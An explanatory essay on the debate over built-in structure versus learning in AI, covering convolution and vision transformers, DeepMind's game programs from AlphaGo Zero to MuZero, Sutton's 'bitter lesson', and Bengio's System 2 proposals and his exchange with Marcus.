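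Manning and LeCun disagreed most clearly about whether structure or learning without labels should come first. Manning thought the right structure would make it possible to learn without labels, while LeCun thought learning without labels would make the structure unnecessary. LeCun's example was the brain, which he said has no innate convolution but still learns to detect edges, as a convolutional network does. He regarded convolution and similar devices mainly as aids to training, and claimed that a network without them would take longer to train but work just as well in the end.

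This removes the apparent contradiction in his remarks about translational invariance. Researchers tested the claim within three years.

On language, later events have mostly supported LeCun's view. The large language models built since then use the transformer, a general network design with no built-in grammatical tree. But they train on far more words than any child hears, which is the inefficiency Manning complained about.

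### Convolution and what replaced it

The small pattern detector in a convolution is a grid of weights. For a grid of three by three, the output at row *i* and column *j* is

y(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b)

where *x* is the brightness of a pixel, *w* is a weight, and *a* and *b* each take the values −1, 0 and 1. If the three weights on the left are −1, those in the middle 0 and those on the right 1, the output is large wherever the image gets brighter from left to right. The network therefore has a detector for vertical edges. If the image moves ten pixels to the right, the pattern of outputs moves with it.

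This design combines two strong assumptions, as a count of the weights shows. A layer that connects each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image to each of 50,176 outputs needs about 2.5 billion weights. The first assumption is locality, that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. If each output depends only on a pixel and its eight neighbours, the number falls to about 450,000. The second assumption is that every position can use the same weights, which reduces the number to nine.

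The distinction helps explain another apparent contradiction. In 2018 LeCun denied that the brain has innate convolution, but in 2019 he said that the connections of the visual cortex are "a little bit like a convolutional net". He seems to have meant that the cortex has locality but does not share weights. He illustrated the role of locality with a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random order. LeCun said the child would never learn to see properly, because signals from neighbouring points would reach distant, unconnected neurons. So he accepted that at least one piece of structure in human vision is innate, and that learning could not make up for its loss.

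In October 2020, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tested whether machines need either assumption. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, they applied a transformer to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each image into patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels and fed these to the network as if they were the words of a sentence. In a transformer's main operation, self-attention, each patch takes in information from all the others, however distant, and the network calculates from their content how much weight to give each one. Every patch also carries a code for its position. At the start of training, these codes don't indicate which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn that.

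With 1.3 million training images, the vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. It caught up when trained on between 14 million and 300 million images. The table compares the best networks on ImageNet, a standard test of identifying what is in a picture. Computing time is given in days on one core of a Google TPU chip.

| Network | Images in first stage of training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Core-days |
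|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, large | 14 million | 85.3% | 230 |
| Vision transformer, large | 303 million | 87.8% | 680 |
| Vision transformer, huge | 303 million | 88.6% | 2,500 |
| BiT-L (convolutional) | 303 million | 87.5% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 1.3 million with labels, about 300 million without | 88.4–88.5% | 12,300 |

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". LeCun had predicted roughly this, except that the network without convolution took less computing time than the networks it was compared with. The researchers warned that other details of training could affect the comparison of computing time.

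The vision transformer still had some built-in structure. Some of its layers share weights by processing every patch separately in the same way, and cutting the image into squares keeps neighbouring pixels together. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removed the squares too and treated each pixel as a separate item. These transformers had no built-in locality and still performed well. If such a network learns its position codes from scratch, scrambling its input as in LeCun's optic nerve example would not hurt it, because nothing in its design depends on which pixels are neighbours. A machine can therefore do without the built-in locality that a child needs, if LeCun is right.

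Convolution had not become a handicap. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that modernized convolutional networks matched or outperformed transformers of similar size, even with large amounts of training data, though those transformers had some locality of their own. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a purely convolutional network on about 4 billion labelled images. It reached 90.3 per cent on ImageNet after 110,000 core-hours, and 90.4 per cent with a change to the final stage of training. They estimated that a vision transformer that scored 90.2 per cent would have needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips. The highest score in this group, 90.88 per cent, came from *CoAtNet* (2021), which combined convolution with attention.

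LeCun was right that a network can learn from data what convolution builds in. But Marcus and Manning were right that this takes more data, since the transformer, which lacks convolution, needed at least ten times as many images to catch up. LeCun worried that a false assumption would eventually limit a network, but this has not happened with convolution, even at 4 billion images. His ten years end in February 2028. Transformers have taken over much of computer vision, partly because the same components can handle text and images, but convolution is not obsolete. In 2026 LeCun was recommending convolutional networks for simulating fluids.

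### How blank was AlphaGo Zero?

Two weeks after the NYU debate, DeepMind announced what looked like a major success for learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The paper described it as "starting *tabula rasa*", from a blank slate.

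The program learns by repeating four steps:

1. A convolutional network looks at the position and gives a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win.
2. A tree search looks ahead 1,600 times. Each time it follows promising moves and replies until it reaches a new position, asks the network to evaluate that position, and uses the answer to revise its opinion of the moves that led there. The number of times it tried each move gives a second set of probabilities, *π*, which is usually better than *p*.
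3. The program chooses a move according to *π* and plays on until the game ends with a result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, together with a small penalty for large weights.

The first part of the formula moves the network's estimate closer to the game's actual result. The second moves the probability it gives each move before the search closer to the probability the search produces. So the search helps train the network as well as choose moves.

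Marcus argued that the slate was far from blank. He found that DeepMind's programmers had supplied at least five things:

- the rules of Go, which the search needs in order to look ahead
- a representation of the board, so that the program did not have to find it in an image
- the symmetries of Go, since a position remains equivalent if one rotates or reflects the board
- convolution, with settings suitable for Go
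- the tree search itself

DeepMind had disclosed this. The abstract mentions the "basic rules", and the methods section lists the rules, the grid and the symmetries as knowledge that the program used. Silver and colleagues used "*tabula rasa*" to mean that they had removed human games and human advice about strategy. That was true, but the phrase implies much more.

The paper also reports how much the search contributed. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one. The same trained network was rated only 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015. The network had clearly learned a great deal about Go, but it had been trained using the search and still needed it to play at a superhuman level.

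Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. The Atari program had no rules or search, so it was closer to a blank slate. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go without success and had not reported the failure. He offered no evidence for this, but his broader inference that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its additional structure is reasonable.

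Marcus also objected to DeepMind's strategy of starting with a program that worked and removing as much built-in structure as possible. He argued that success would show only what is enough for similar tasks. Go is a two-player game with no chance or hidden information, unlike most of life. In his November lecture, LeCun called the game programs an incredible engineering achievement, but he too thought it unclear whether their methods applied to AI more generally, because a program can play millions of simulated games but cannot practise millions of times in the real world.

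### Taking out the rules and the search

DeepMind continued to remove built-in knowledge from its game programs. AlphaZero, which it announced in December 2017, was still given the rules, but it used one method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Because chess has no rotational symmetry, DeepMind stopped using board symmetry to help the program in all three games. AlphaZero still did slightly better at Go than the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

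Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed most of those in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, which introduced MuZero. MuZero learns three functions. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the second predicts how these numbers will change after a move and what reward will follow, and the third suggests moves and estimates the final result. When the program looks ahead, it uses the second function in place of the rules. The numbers only have to lead to correct predictions of rewards, results and good moves, and don't have to correspond to a board.

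MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041 per cent, on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human tester's score is 100 per cent. The best earlier program had reached 1,921 per cent.

This partly contradicted Marcus, who had written that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had on its own. MuZero played both with fewer built-in facts than AlphaZero, but it still had the search, which the Atari program had worked without. MuZero is also similar to what LeCun had asked for, a machine that learns a model of its world and tries out actions in that model before acting. But it needed rewards and enormous amounts of practice, which he did not want. Training on each Atari game took 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of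 continuous play.

Marcus cared most about the search. Nativists had long argued that people need innate machinery for handling trees to learn language, and he thought it ironic that DeepMind could not master board games without trees either. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) reported a program that mastered chess without searching a tree during play. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the chance of winning from a position and a possible move. To play, the program evaluates each legal move once and chooses the best. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

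The network learned from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches very deeply. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate the possible moves, which produced about 15 billion examples. At a twentieth of a second each, this is about 24 years of searching. The result shows that a network can learn much of what a search discovers and then play well without one, but not that it could have discovered the same things without a search. The program also had some trouble finishing games. When it was winning easily, many moves looked equally good and it could switch between them without making progress, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

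| Built in | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero | Chess transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for looking ahead | Yes | Yes | No, learned | No looking ahead |
| Legal moves in the current position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coded board position | Yes | Yes | Yes (screen images for Atari) | Yes, as text |
| Symmetries of the board | Yes | No | No | No |
| Convolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
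| Tree search during play | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of the training examples | Its own games | Its own games | Its own games | Stockfish's evaluations |

Nearly every item on Marcus's list is missing from at least one of these programs, but every program has at least one of the items. Each had to get the missing structure from another source. MuZero learned its substitute for the rules from vast numbers of games, and the chess transformer learned to evaluate moves from another program's search. Marcus had also said that he would be astonished if a Go program could do equally well without convolution, or an equivalent, in a comparable amount of training. The chess transformer does not use convolution, but it is not a fair test of that prediction because it learned from the results of another program's search.

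### The bitter lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn from rewards), turned this pattern into a general argument. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he claimed that during 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power had eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He thought the main reason was that computing power had kept getting cheaper. A researcher with a few years to finish a project can do best by building in knowledge of the problem, but far more computing power becomes available over a slightly longer period.

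Sutton supported this with four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers had written programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but deep learning replaced these with networks that had little built in beyond convolution and a few kinds of invariance.

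Sutton claimed that built-in knowledge helps in the short term but then holds back progress, because it makes a system more complicated and less able to use additional computing power. He also argued that the contents of minds are too complex to write down in a simple form, and he gave space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries as examples of what researchers should stop trying to build in. These examples are close to the part of Marcus's list that came from Spelke. Sutton thought designers should build in only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

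For Sutton those methods are search and learning, so both sides could cite the game programs as evidence. Marcus counted AlphaGo Zero's tree search as innate structure, while Sutton counted search as a general method that improves with more computing power. They agreed about what was in the program, and their disagreement is partly about which kinds of built-in structure matter. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness described Marcus's side as wanting more "domain-specific" machinery. A search that works for Go, chess and Atari is not very domain-specific, but the rules of Go are, and MuZero learned them.

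Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in places where Sutton was not counting it. People designed convolution to deal with objects that can appear anywhere in an image, and they still had to design a suitable network for each new kind of problem. Brooks also pointed out that current networks lacked colour constancy, the ability to see an object as the same colour under different lighting, and he blamed this for mistakes such as reading a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit. He added that large networks needed huge datasets, which a child does not, and much more power than the roughly 20 watts a brain uses. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper as it had.

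Brooks predicted that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation if it had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers did badly with 1.3 million images and needed 10 to 230 times as many to do well. The increase in computing time was much smaller, and at the scale Smith and colleagues studied, transformers needed roughly as much as networks with that knowledge built in. Brooks was wrong about this, at least for large systems, but his general point about hidden ingenuity seems right. The transformer is itself a clever design, and people had to collect and label 303 million images.

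Smith and colleagues thought their results reinforced the bitter lesson, because the amounts of data and computing power mattered more than the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer. This supports Sutton's claim about what matters most, but not his claim that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way, since the convolutional network has more of it and did just as well. Smith and colleagues also limited their conclusion to "sensibly designed" models, which must be able to represent complicated functions and pass the training signal reliably through their layers. Brooks could have replied that finding sensible designs took researchers several decades.

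Many people later treated large language models as the best confirmation of Sutton's essay, since they improved so much with more data and computing power. Sutton doubted this in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that language models use a great deal of computing power, but said that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expected them to run short of text and then lose to systems that learn from their own experience. If that happened, language models would become another example of the essay's lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

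On this reading, the AlphaGo that learned from human games resembles a language model, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, shows what might replace language models. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily generate its own experience, and the result of each game shows how well it played. Sutton's proposal depends on finding similar experience and feedback outside Go. LeCun shares Sutton's doubts about language models, but he had already rejected learning mainly from rewards as far too slow, so he wanted machines to watch the world before they acted in it.

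## Bengio's case for reasoning within deep learning

Bengio had already accepted one of Marcus's main criticisms before they debated in Montreal. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, published eleven months earlier, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) wrote that current methods "seem weak when they are required to generalize beyond the training distribution", meaning the range of situations that the training examples come from. Marcus later quoted this with approval. But Bengio thought that neural networks could learn to reason if researchers gave them a few more general assumptions about the world, and he did not accept that classical symbolic AI, with its hand-written rules, was the remedy.

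### What Bengio granted and what he denied

Researchers usually test a network on new examples from the same source as the training examples. A network can pass this test and still fail when circumstances change. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) uses two equations to illustrate this. A formula in which a country's GDP grows by 5 per cent a year may fit one period well but will fail if something important in the economy changes, whereas E = mc² holds whatever else changes. Bengio wanted networks to learn more knowledge that, like E = mc², stays true when circumstances change.

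Bengio was particularly interested in what linguists call systematic generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar ideas. For example, a reader can follow a science fiction story about impossible events, which no number of examples from ordinary life would include. In *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, the slides for a February 2020 talk, Bengio (2020) described current deep learning as not very successful at this.

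In the same slides, he listed what he thought an AI system needed in order to avoid the pitfalls of rule-based symbolic AI:

- efficient learning from large amounts of data
- concepts that connect to perception and action, so that "chair" is more than a label in a program
- distributed representations, which describe each concept with many numbers and give similar concepts similar numbers
- a trained sense of which lines of reasoning to try, because there are far too many to search them all
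- a way to handle uncertainty

He also listed what he wanted to keep from the symbolic programme, including systematic generalization, knowledge in small exchangeable pieces, and the ability to manipulate variables, instances and references. Marcus had been asking for much the same things, but the two disagreed about how to build them.

### System 1 and System 2

Bengio described the missing abilities with two labels that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized in 2011. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious, while System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people can usually put its steps into words. Goyal and Bengio give the example of someone driving home from work. On a familiar road the driver can chat with a passenger, but if construction blocks the way, the driver has to concentrate and may ask the passenger to be quiet.

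Bengio thought current deep learning was good at System 1 tasks, such as recognising objects, and that future deep learning should add System 2. This was the subject of his NeurIPS talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. According to *The Best Way Forward For AI*, he chose the talk as a reading for the Montreal debate, held twelve days after it. Marcus writes that the limits of existing networks were central to the talk.

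System 2 matters for generalization because people seem to use it when habit fails them. A driver who hears a new traffic rule can apply it immediately, though slowly and awkwardly, without practising on thousands of examples. With practice, the rule becomes a habit and moves to System 1. Bengio suggested that the ability to handle new situations evolved because people often face them, many caused by other people's actions.

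Bengio did not think of System 2 as a separate reasoning program that engineers could attach to a network. Goyal and Bengio compare conscious thought to the tip of an iceberg, because even planning depends on intuition to suggest possible plans. This is a reasonable argument for keeping reasoning and perception closely connected, but it comes from human psychology. It does not show which design would give a machine the same abilities, so Bengio had to propose specific mechanisms.

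### Passing a value along with its name

The first of these mechanisms is attention, the operation that vision transformers apply to patches of an image. In an ordinary network the connections are fixed, so each unit always receives its numbers from the same sources. With attention, a part of the network can choose its sources anew for each input. It produces a list of numbers called a query, and every possible source has a list called a key and some content called a value. The formula is

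Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. The softmax turns the matches between query and keys into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result is an average of the values with those weights.

Suppose a network tracks four things in a scene, and one of its modules needs the height of the ball. The module sends the query (8, 0, 0, 0).

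| Source | Key | Height in metres (the value) | Match | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.948 |
| Box | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Hand | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Floor | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.017 |

1. To compare the query with the ball's key, the network multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives 8. The other three keys give 0.
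2. It divides by √4, or 2, so the matches are 4, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each match, which gives about 54.6 for the ball and 1 for each of the others. Dividing by the total of 57.6 gives the weights.
4. The average height, using these weights, is about 1.95 metres.

The module now has nearly the right number. But the box is also two metres up, so the number alone does not show which object it belongs to. Bengio proposed sending the key with the value, as a kind of name. If the network averages the keys with the same weights, the module also receives (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017), which clearly identifies the ball.

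The module can then pass this name to another part of the network. That part can multiply the name by 8 and use the result as a new query to look up the ball's speed, with a weight of 0.93 on the ball. Programmers call this indirection: one part of a program gives another a reference to a thing, not only its current value.

Goyal and Bengio argue that attention amounts to a form of variable binding. The query describes a slot, like a variable in a program, and any object with a suitable key can fill it. The network then performs the same computation on whatever is in the slot. In a later lecture, *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning* (2021), Bengio used the sentence "if I had dropped the ZOG, it would have fallen on the ground". Nobody knows what a zog is, but if it is something one can drop, the same knowledge about falling applies to it. Marcus had made the same point with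 his invented word "blicket".

In the example, attention also lost some precision when one module passed the name to another. The weight on the ball fell from 0.95 to 0.93, whereas a reference in an ordinary program stays exact however often the program passes it on. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that current attention lacks discrete types, definite choices and a way to reason about which modules and variables to combine. Attention also has to learn useful keys, which the example assumed.

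### The consciousness prior

Attention can select a few things at a time, but this helps only if a few things are enough to think with. Bengio made this assumption explicit in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017). He used "consciousness" only for what a person is paying attention to and could report, and he set aside questions about what experience feels like.

Bengio proposed a network with two internal states. The first is a very large list of numbers that summarizes all the information currently available to the system, most of which would be unconscious in a person. The second is a short list, a "thought", which attention selects from the first. Training should favour representations in which these thoughts are true or useful statements about the world.

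In later work, Bengio expressed the same assumption as a claim about probabilities. Suppose that the variables x₁ to xₙ describe a situation in terms of concepts such as objects and actions. The probability of any complete situation is then

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/Z) × f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … × fₘ(Sₘ)

Each factor *f* is a piece of knowledge that assigns a high number to likely combinations of values for a small group of variables *S*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, one factor might connect three variables: whether a hand was holding a ball, whether it let go, and where the ball is a moment later. Bengio claims that each factor needs only a few variables. Without this restriction, the formula could describe any joint distribution, because a single factor could include all the variables.

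This would make learning much easier. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and a table of their probabilities would need almost as many separate numbers. If 20 factors with three variables each are enough, the network needs only 20 × 8 = 160 numbers.

The assumption seems plausible for concepts that people can name, because an ordinary sentence can be informative while mentioning only a few of them. It is less plausible for pixels. Bengio's example was a pile of blocks near the edge of a table. A person can often predict whether the blocks will fall off, but nobody can predict every pixel of the resulting picture. LeCun later drew a similar conclusion when he gave up predicting pixels in favour of abstract descriptions.

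The 2017 paper made a proposal but reported no experiments, and Bengio left a serious problem open. If training rewards the network only for accurate predictions, its attention mechanism can select something trivial to predict and the network can learn nothing useful. He suggested that rewards from acting in the world might eventually solve this, and that some randomness might lead the mechanism to select a wider range of things.

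### Modules that compete

If knowledge comes in small pieces, a network might also work better when divided into pieces. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) divided a network into modules that each keep their own memory and mostly work independently. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) later explained that the modules use attention to compete for the current input at each moment, and only the few most relevant become active. Each active module updates its memory in its own way, then uses a second attention mechanism to get information from other modules.

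Goyal and Bengio use bouncing balls as an example. Most of the time each ball moves by itself, so a separate module could track each ball and ignore the others. The modules need to exchange information only when two balls collide. Goyal and colleagues reported that the modules specialized, and that the network generalized much better on tasks where some features differed systematically between training and testing.

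Bengio later added a shared workspace. He took the idea from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised parts of the brain compete to put information into a small space that all of them can read. In his 2021 lecture, he reported a large improvement in a very small environment, an unfamiliar four-room maze where a program had to find a target. The version with a workspace succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the modules alone and 62 per cent for a standard recurrent network.

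### Finding the cause from the speed of learning

Marcus had complained that networks learn which things occur together without learning what causes what. Bengio and colleagues tried to learn from data which of two things causes the other. Examples from one unchanging situation are usually not enough for this. A network can learn how likely rain is and how likely people are to open umbrellas when it rains, or how likely open umbrellas are and how likely it is to be raining when people have them open. Both descriptions fit the same observations equally well.

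The difference appears when something changes. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, and a person opens an umbrella on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. The person then moves to a place where it rains on half of days, and keeps the same habits.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| **Right model: rain causes umbrellas** | | |
| Chance of rain | 20% | 50% |
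| Chance of an umbrella if it rains | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of an umbrella if it is dry | 10% | 10% |
| **Wrong model: umbrellas cause rain** | | |
| Chance of an umbrella | 26% | 50% |
| Chance of rain if there is an umbrella | 69% | 90% |
| Chance of rain if there is no umbrella | 3% | 10% |

A learner that starts with the right model should need fewer new examples to adapt than one that starts with the wrong model, because it has to change only one number instead of all three.

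The gap grows quickly with the number of possible values. Bengio and colleagues considered a cause *A* and an effect *B* that can each take ten values. The probabilities of *A* require 9 free numbers, because the tenth follows from the rest, and the probabilities of *B* for each value of *A* require 10 × 9 = 90. If only the probabilities of *A* change, the right model has to relearn 9 numbers. The wrong model, which has one table for *B* and another for *A* given *B*, has to relearn all 99, because both tables depend on the probabilities of *A*. If each variable has N possible values, the counts are N − 1 and N² − 1.

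They tested this by simulation, with 100 different starting situations and 100 changes to each. The right model typically adapted faster. The difference was greatest during the first 10 to 20 new examples and eventually disappeared, because with enough data even the wrong model can relearn everything.

Bengio and colleagues then used the speed of adaptation to teach the system the direction of the cause. The system stores a number γ and converts it into a probability, sigmoid(γ), that *A* causes *B*. After each change in the situation, gradient descent adjusts γ to reduce

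R = −log[sigmoid(γ) × L₁ + (1 − sigmoid(γ)) × L₂]

where *L₁* is the probability that the first model gave to the new data while it was adapting, and *L₂* is the same for the second model. If γ starts at 0, the system considers both directions equally likely. Suppose the first model gave the new data 7.4 times the probability that the second did. With a learning rate of 1, γ then rises to 0.38, and the probability that *A* causes *B* rises from 50 to 59 per cent. More changes of this kind would push it further.

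The claim "*A* causes *B*" is either true or false, but a network can assign it a degree of confidence and adjust that confidence gradually. This partly answers LeCun's objection that logic is incompatible with gradient descent.

The researchers acknowledged most of the method's limits. They used artificial data and assumed that a change affects only one or a few mechanisms. If the change affects how *B* depends on *A*, the right model must relearn 90 numbers and the wrong one usually 99, so there is little difference to detect. They also started with *A* and *B* already identified, though they went on to explore how a network might find such variables in raw data. In his 2020 slides, Bengio cited further work by Nan Rosemary Ke and colleagues that recovered small networks of causes. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) found the adaptation test slow and proposed measuring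 how well each model predicts the new data without waiting for it to adapt.

### Bengio's list and Marcus's list

All of these proposals build in what Goyal and Bengio call inductive biases, and the two say openly that deep learning needs more of them. They list seven that networks already used, including convolution, attention and the use of many layers, and propose six more. Several have close counterparts on the list of ten elements that Marcus presented at NYU.

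| Proposed by Goyal and Bengio | What it means | Nearest element on Marcus's list |
|---|---|---|
| High-level variables play a causal role | The network should describe the world as things that act on one another | Causality, and representations of objects |
| Changes come from interventions | When the world changes, usually only a few variables or mechanisms have changed | None |
| Knowledge is generic | A rule about falling should apply to any object of the right type | Operations over variables |
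| Dependencies are sparse | Each rule involves only a few variables | None |
| Causal chains are short | To explain an outcome, the network should connect a few events, even if they are far apart in time | Causality |
| Processing depends on context | Goals and expectations should influence how the network interprets its input | None |

Bengio's assumptions differ from Marcus's mainly in being more abstract. Marcus wanted to consider built-in notions of places, paths, obstacles and persistent objects. Bengio's list would prepare a network to find objects and causes but leave it to learn what they are and how they behave. Goyal and Bengio hoped that a few principles could explain intelligence, "rather than an encyclopedic list of heuristics".

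This explains why Bengio worried in Montreal about priors that take many bits to specify. In his slides seven weeks later, he argued that evolution was more likely to discover simple, general priors, which would be useful in more situations. This is plausible, but evolution could also have produced more specific priors, such as whatever allows the newborn ibex in Marcus's example to walk on a cliff.

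Goyal and Bengio also describe a prior as "training data in disguise", since a network with a good one needs fewer examples. They add that its advantage may shrink with very large datasets, as convolution's did, so they wanted researchers to test new priors on unfamiliar situations where few examples are available. If the advantage does shrink, a company with enough data may see little reason to use such priors.

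### The exchange in Montreal

At Mila, Bengio and Marcus each gave a short presentation, then discussed their differences and took questions. They agreed that current networks are weak outside their training distribution and, as Smith reported, found common ground on hybrid systems. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* describes the conversation as remarkably civil. Marcus was sympathetic to Bengio's work on causes and modules but doubted it would be enough, because he wanted systems that could acquire abstract knowledge and use it to reason about detailed internal models of the world.

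Marcus and Bengio may have meant different things by "hybrid". In a 2022 essay for Noema, Marcus argued that a system is a hybrid if it uses both symbols and neural networks, even if it learned to use the symbols. Bengio wanted a single network that does everything with lists of numbers. If such a network succeeded, they might agree on how it worked, but Marcus could still call it a hybrid and Bengio could call it deep learning.

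Much of the argument was therefore about what "deep learning" means. According to Marcus, who spoke to MIT Technology Review in 2020, Bengio said in the debate that deep learning's only commitment was to be based on the brain. Marcus found this strange, because Danny Lange, the other speaker at the 2020 event, defended deep learning but was sceptical of imitating the brain. LeCun had given a different definition in 2018, based on learning by gradient descent. Bengio posted his own definition four days after the debate, and Marcus published a reply the same day, titled *A research program is not a set of techniques*.

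Whether deep learning is a set of techniques or a research programme affects what counts as a failure. One can test a set of techniques, such as the networks researchers were using in 2017, and conclude that they need something else, whereas researchers can respond to each failure of a programme by extending it. Goyal and Bengio clearly treat deep learning as a programme. They describe the progress from simple layered networks to convolution and then transformers as an incomplete advance towards its "original goals". Scientists often improve theories this way, and it isn't dishonest, but a critic can fairly object if every success counts in the programme's favour and no failure counts against it.

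Marcus and Bengio also used the word "symbol" differently. For Marcus, a symbol is a code for something, such as the binary digits that stand for a letter, and he thought all current systems used symbols in this sense. He cared more about whether a system has operations over variables. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton use a narrower definition. In classical AI, they write, a symbol has no meaningful internal structure, and its meaning comes entirely from its relations to other symbols. A neural network instead gives "Tuesday" and "Thursday" similar lists of numbers, so much of what it learns about one applies automatically to the other.

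Marcus's accounts of the debate seem to conflict. In 2020 he wrote that Bengio had talked about passing variables by name, which Marcus called a standard technique for manipulating symbols. In 2022 he wrote that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation". The accounts can both be true if Bengio was denying only the need for classical symbols and hand-written rules.

By Marcus's definition, though, Bengio was proposing most of what symbol manipulation requires. The slots that attention fills are variables, the objects are instances, and attention binds one to the other. The only other requirement is an operation that works for every instance. A programmer can guarantee this for a copy instruction, but a network has to learn its operations from examples, and they may fail on an unfamiliar object even if attention selects it correctly. Bengio had therefore proposed a trainable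 version of variable binding without showing that it would be as reliable as the classical version.

### Had Bengio changed his position?

Three days after the debate, Marcus published a post, *The Deep Learning Pivot*, and Bengio posted a response the same day. There is some evidence that Bengio's position had changed. In his Noema essay, Marcus quotes a 2015 *Nature* article in which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wanted to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". By 2020 Bengio was listing variables, instances and references among the things he wanted from a network.

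But Bengio's published views were fairly consistent. The 2015 article said that this replacement would need new paradigms, which implies that existing networks were not enough. In 2017, more than two years before the debate, he was already proposing that networks refer to variables by name, and he wrote that he did not want to return to the symbolic forms of classical AI. He still held this view in 2020 and 2021.

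Bengio seems to have accepted, as goals for deep learning, more of the abilities that Marcus and other critics had said were missing, while still believing that trained networks could supply them. His papers show a more gradual change than the word "pivot" suggests. Marcus was right, however, that by 2019 Bengio's goals looked much more like those of symbolic AI than the rhetoric of 2015 had suggested.

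Bengio moved a little closer to the symbolic side after the debate. One of his slides from 2021 is headed "Discrete, symbolic, abstract concepts". He suggested that if modules could exchange only discrete messages, a little like words, it would be easier to replace one module with another. Goyal and Bengio cite experiments in which such a restriction improved generalization to unfamiliar cases.

### What became of the programme

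In their Turing lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton adopted much of Bengio's programme. They wrote that deep learning had fundamental deficiencies that scaling alone could not overcome. It needed too many examples and performed poorly when the data distribution changed, and its use for System 2 tasks was "still in its infancy". They named transformers and recurrent independent mechanisms as initial steps towards networks that recombine what they have already learned.

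Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton ended their 2021 paper "Deep Learning for AI" by comparing their goals with those of symbolic AI. They wanted networks to reason, recombine pieces of knowledge, and manipulate variables, types and instances, all with real-valued vectors. Bengio had listed almost the same goals in February 2020.

Attention has been by far the most successful of the mechanisms Bengio discussed. Leading language models use transformers, which apply it repeatedly. But its success is weak evidence for the programme he presented in 2019, because attention was already standard by then. His group had introduced a form of it for translation in 2014, and his slides described it as the state of the art in language processing. Its success shows that he was right about the importance of letting a network select its inputs, but not that his further proposals were necessary.

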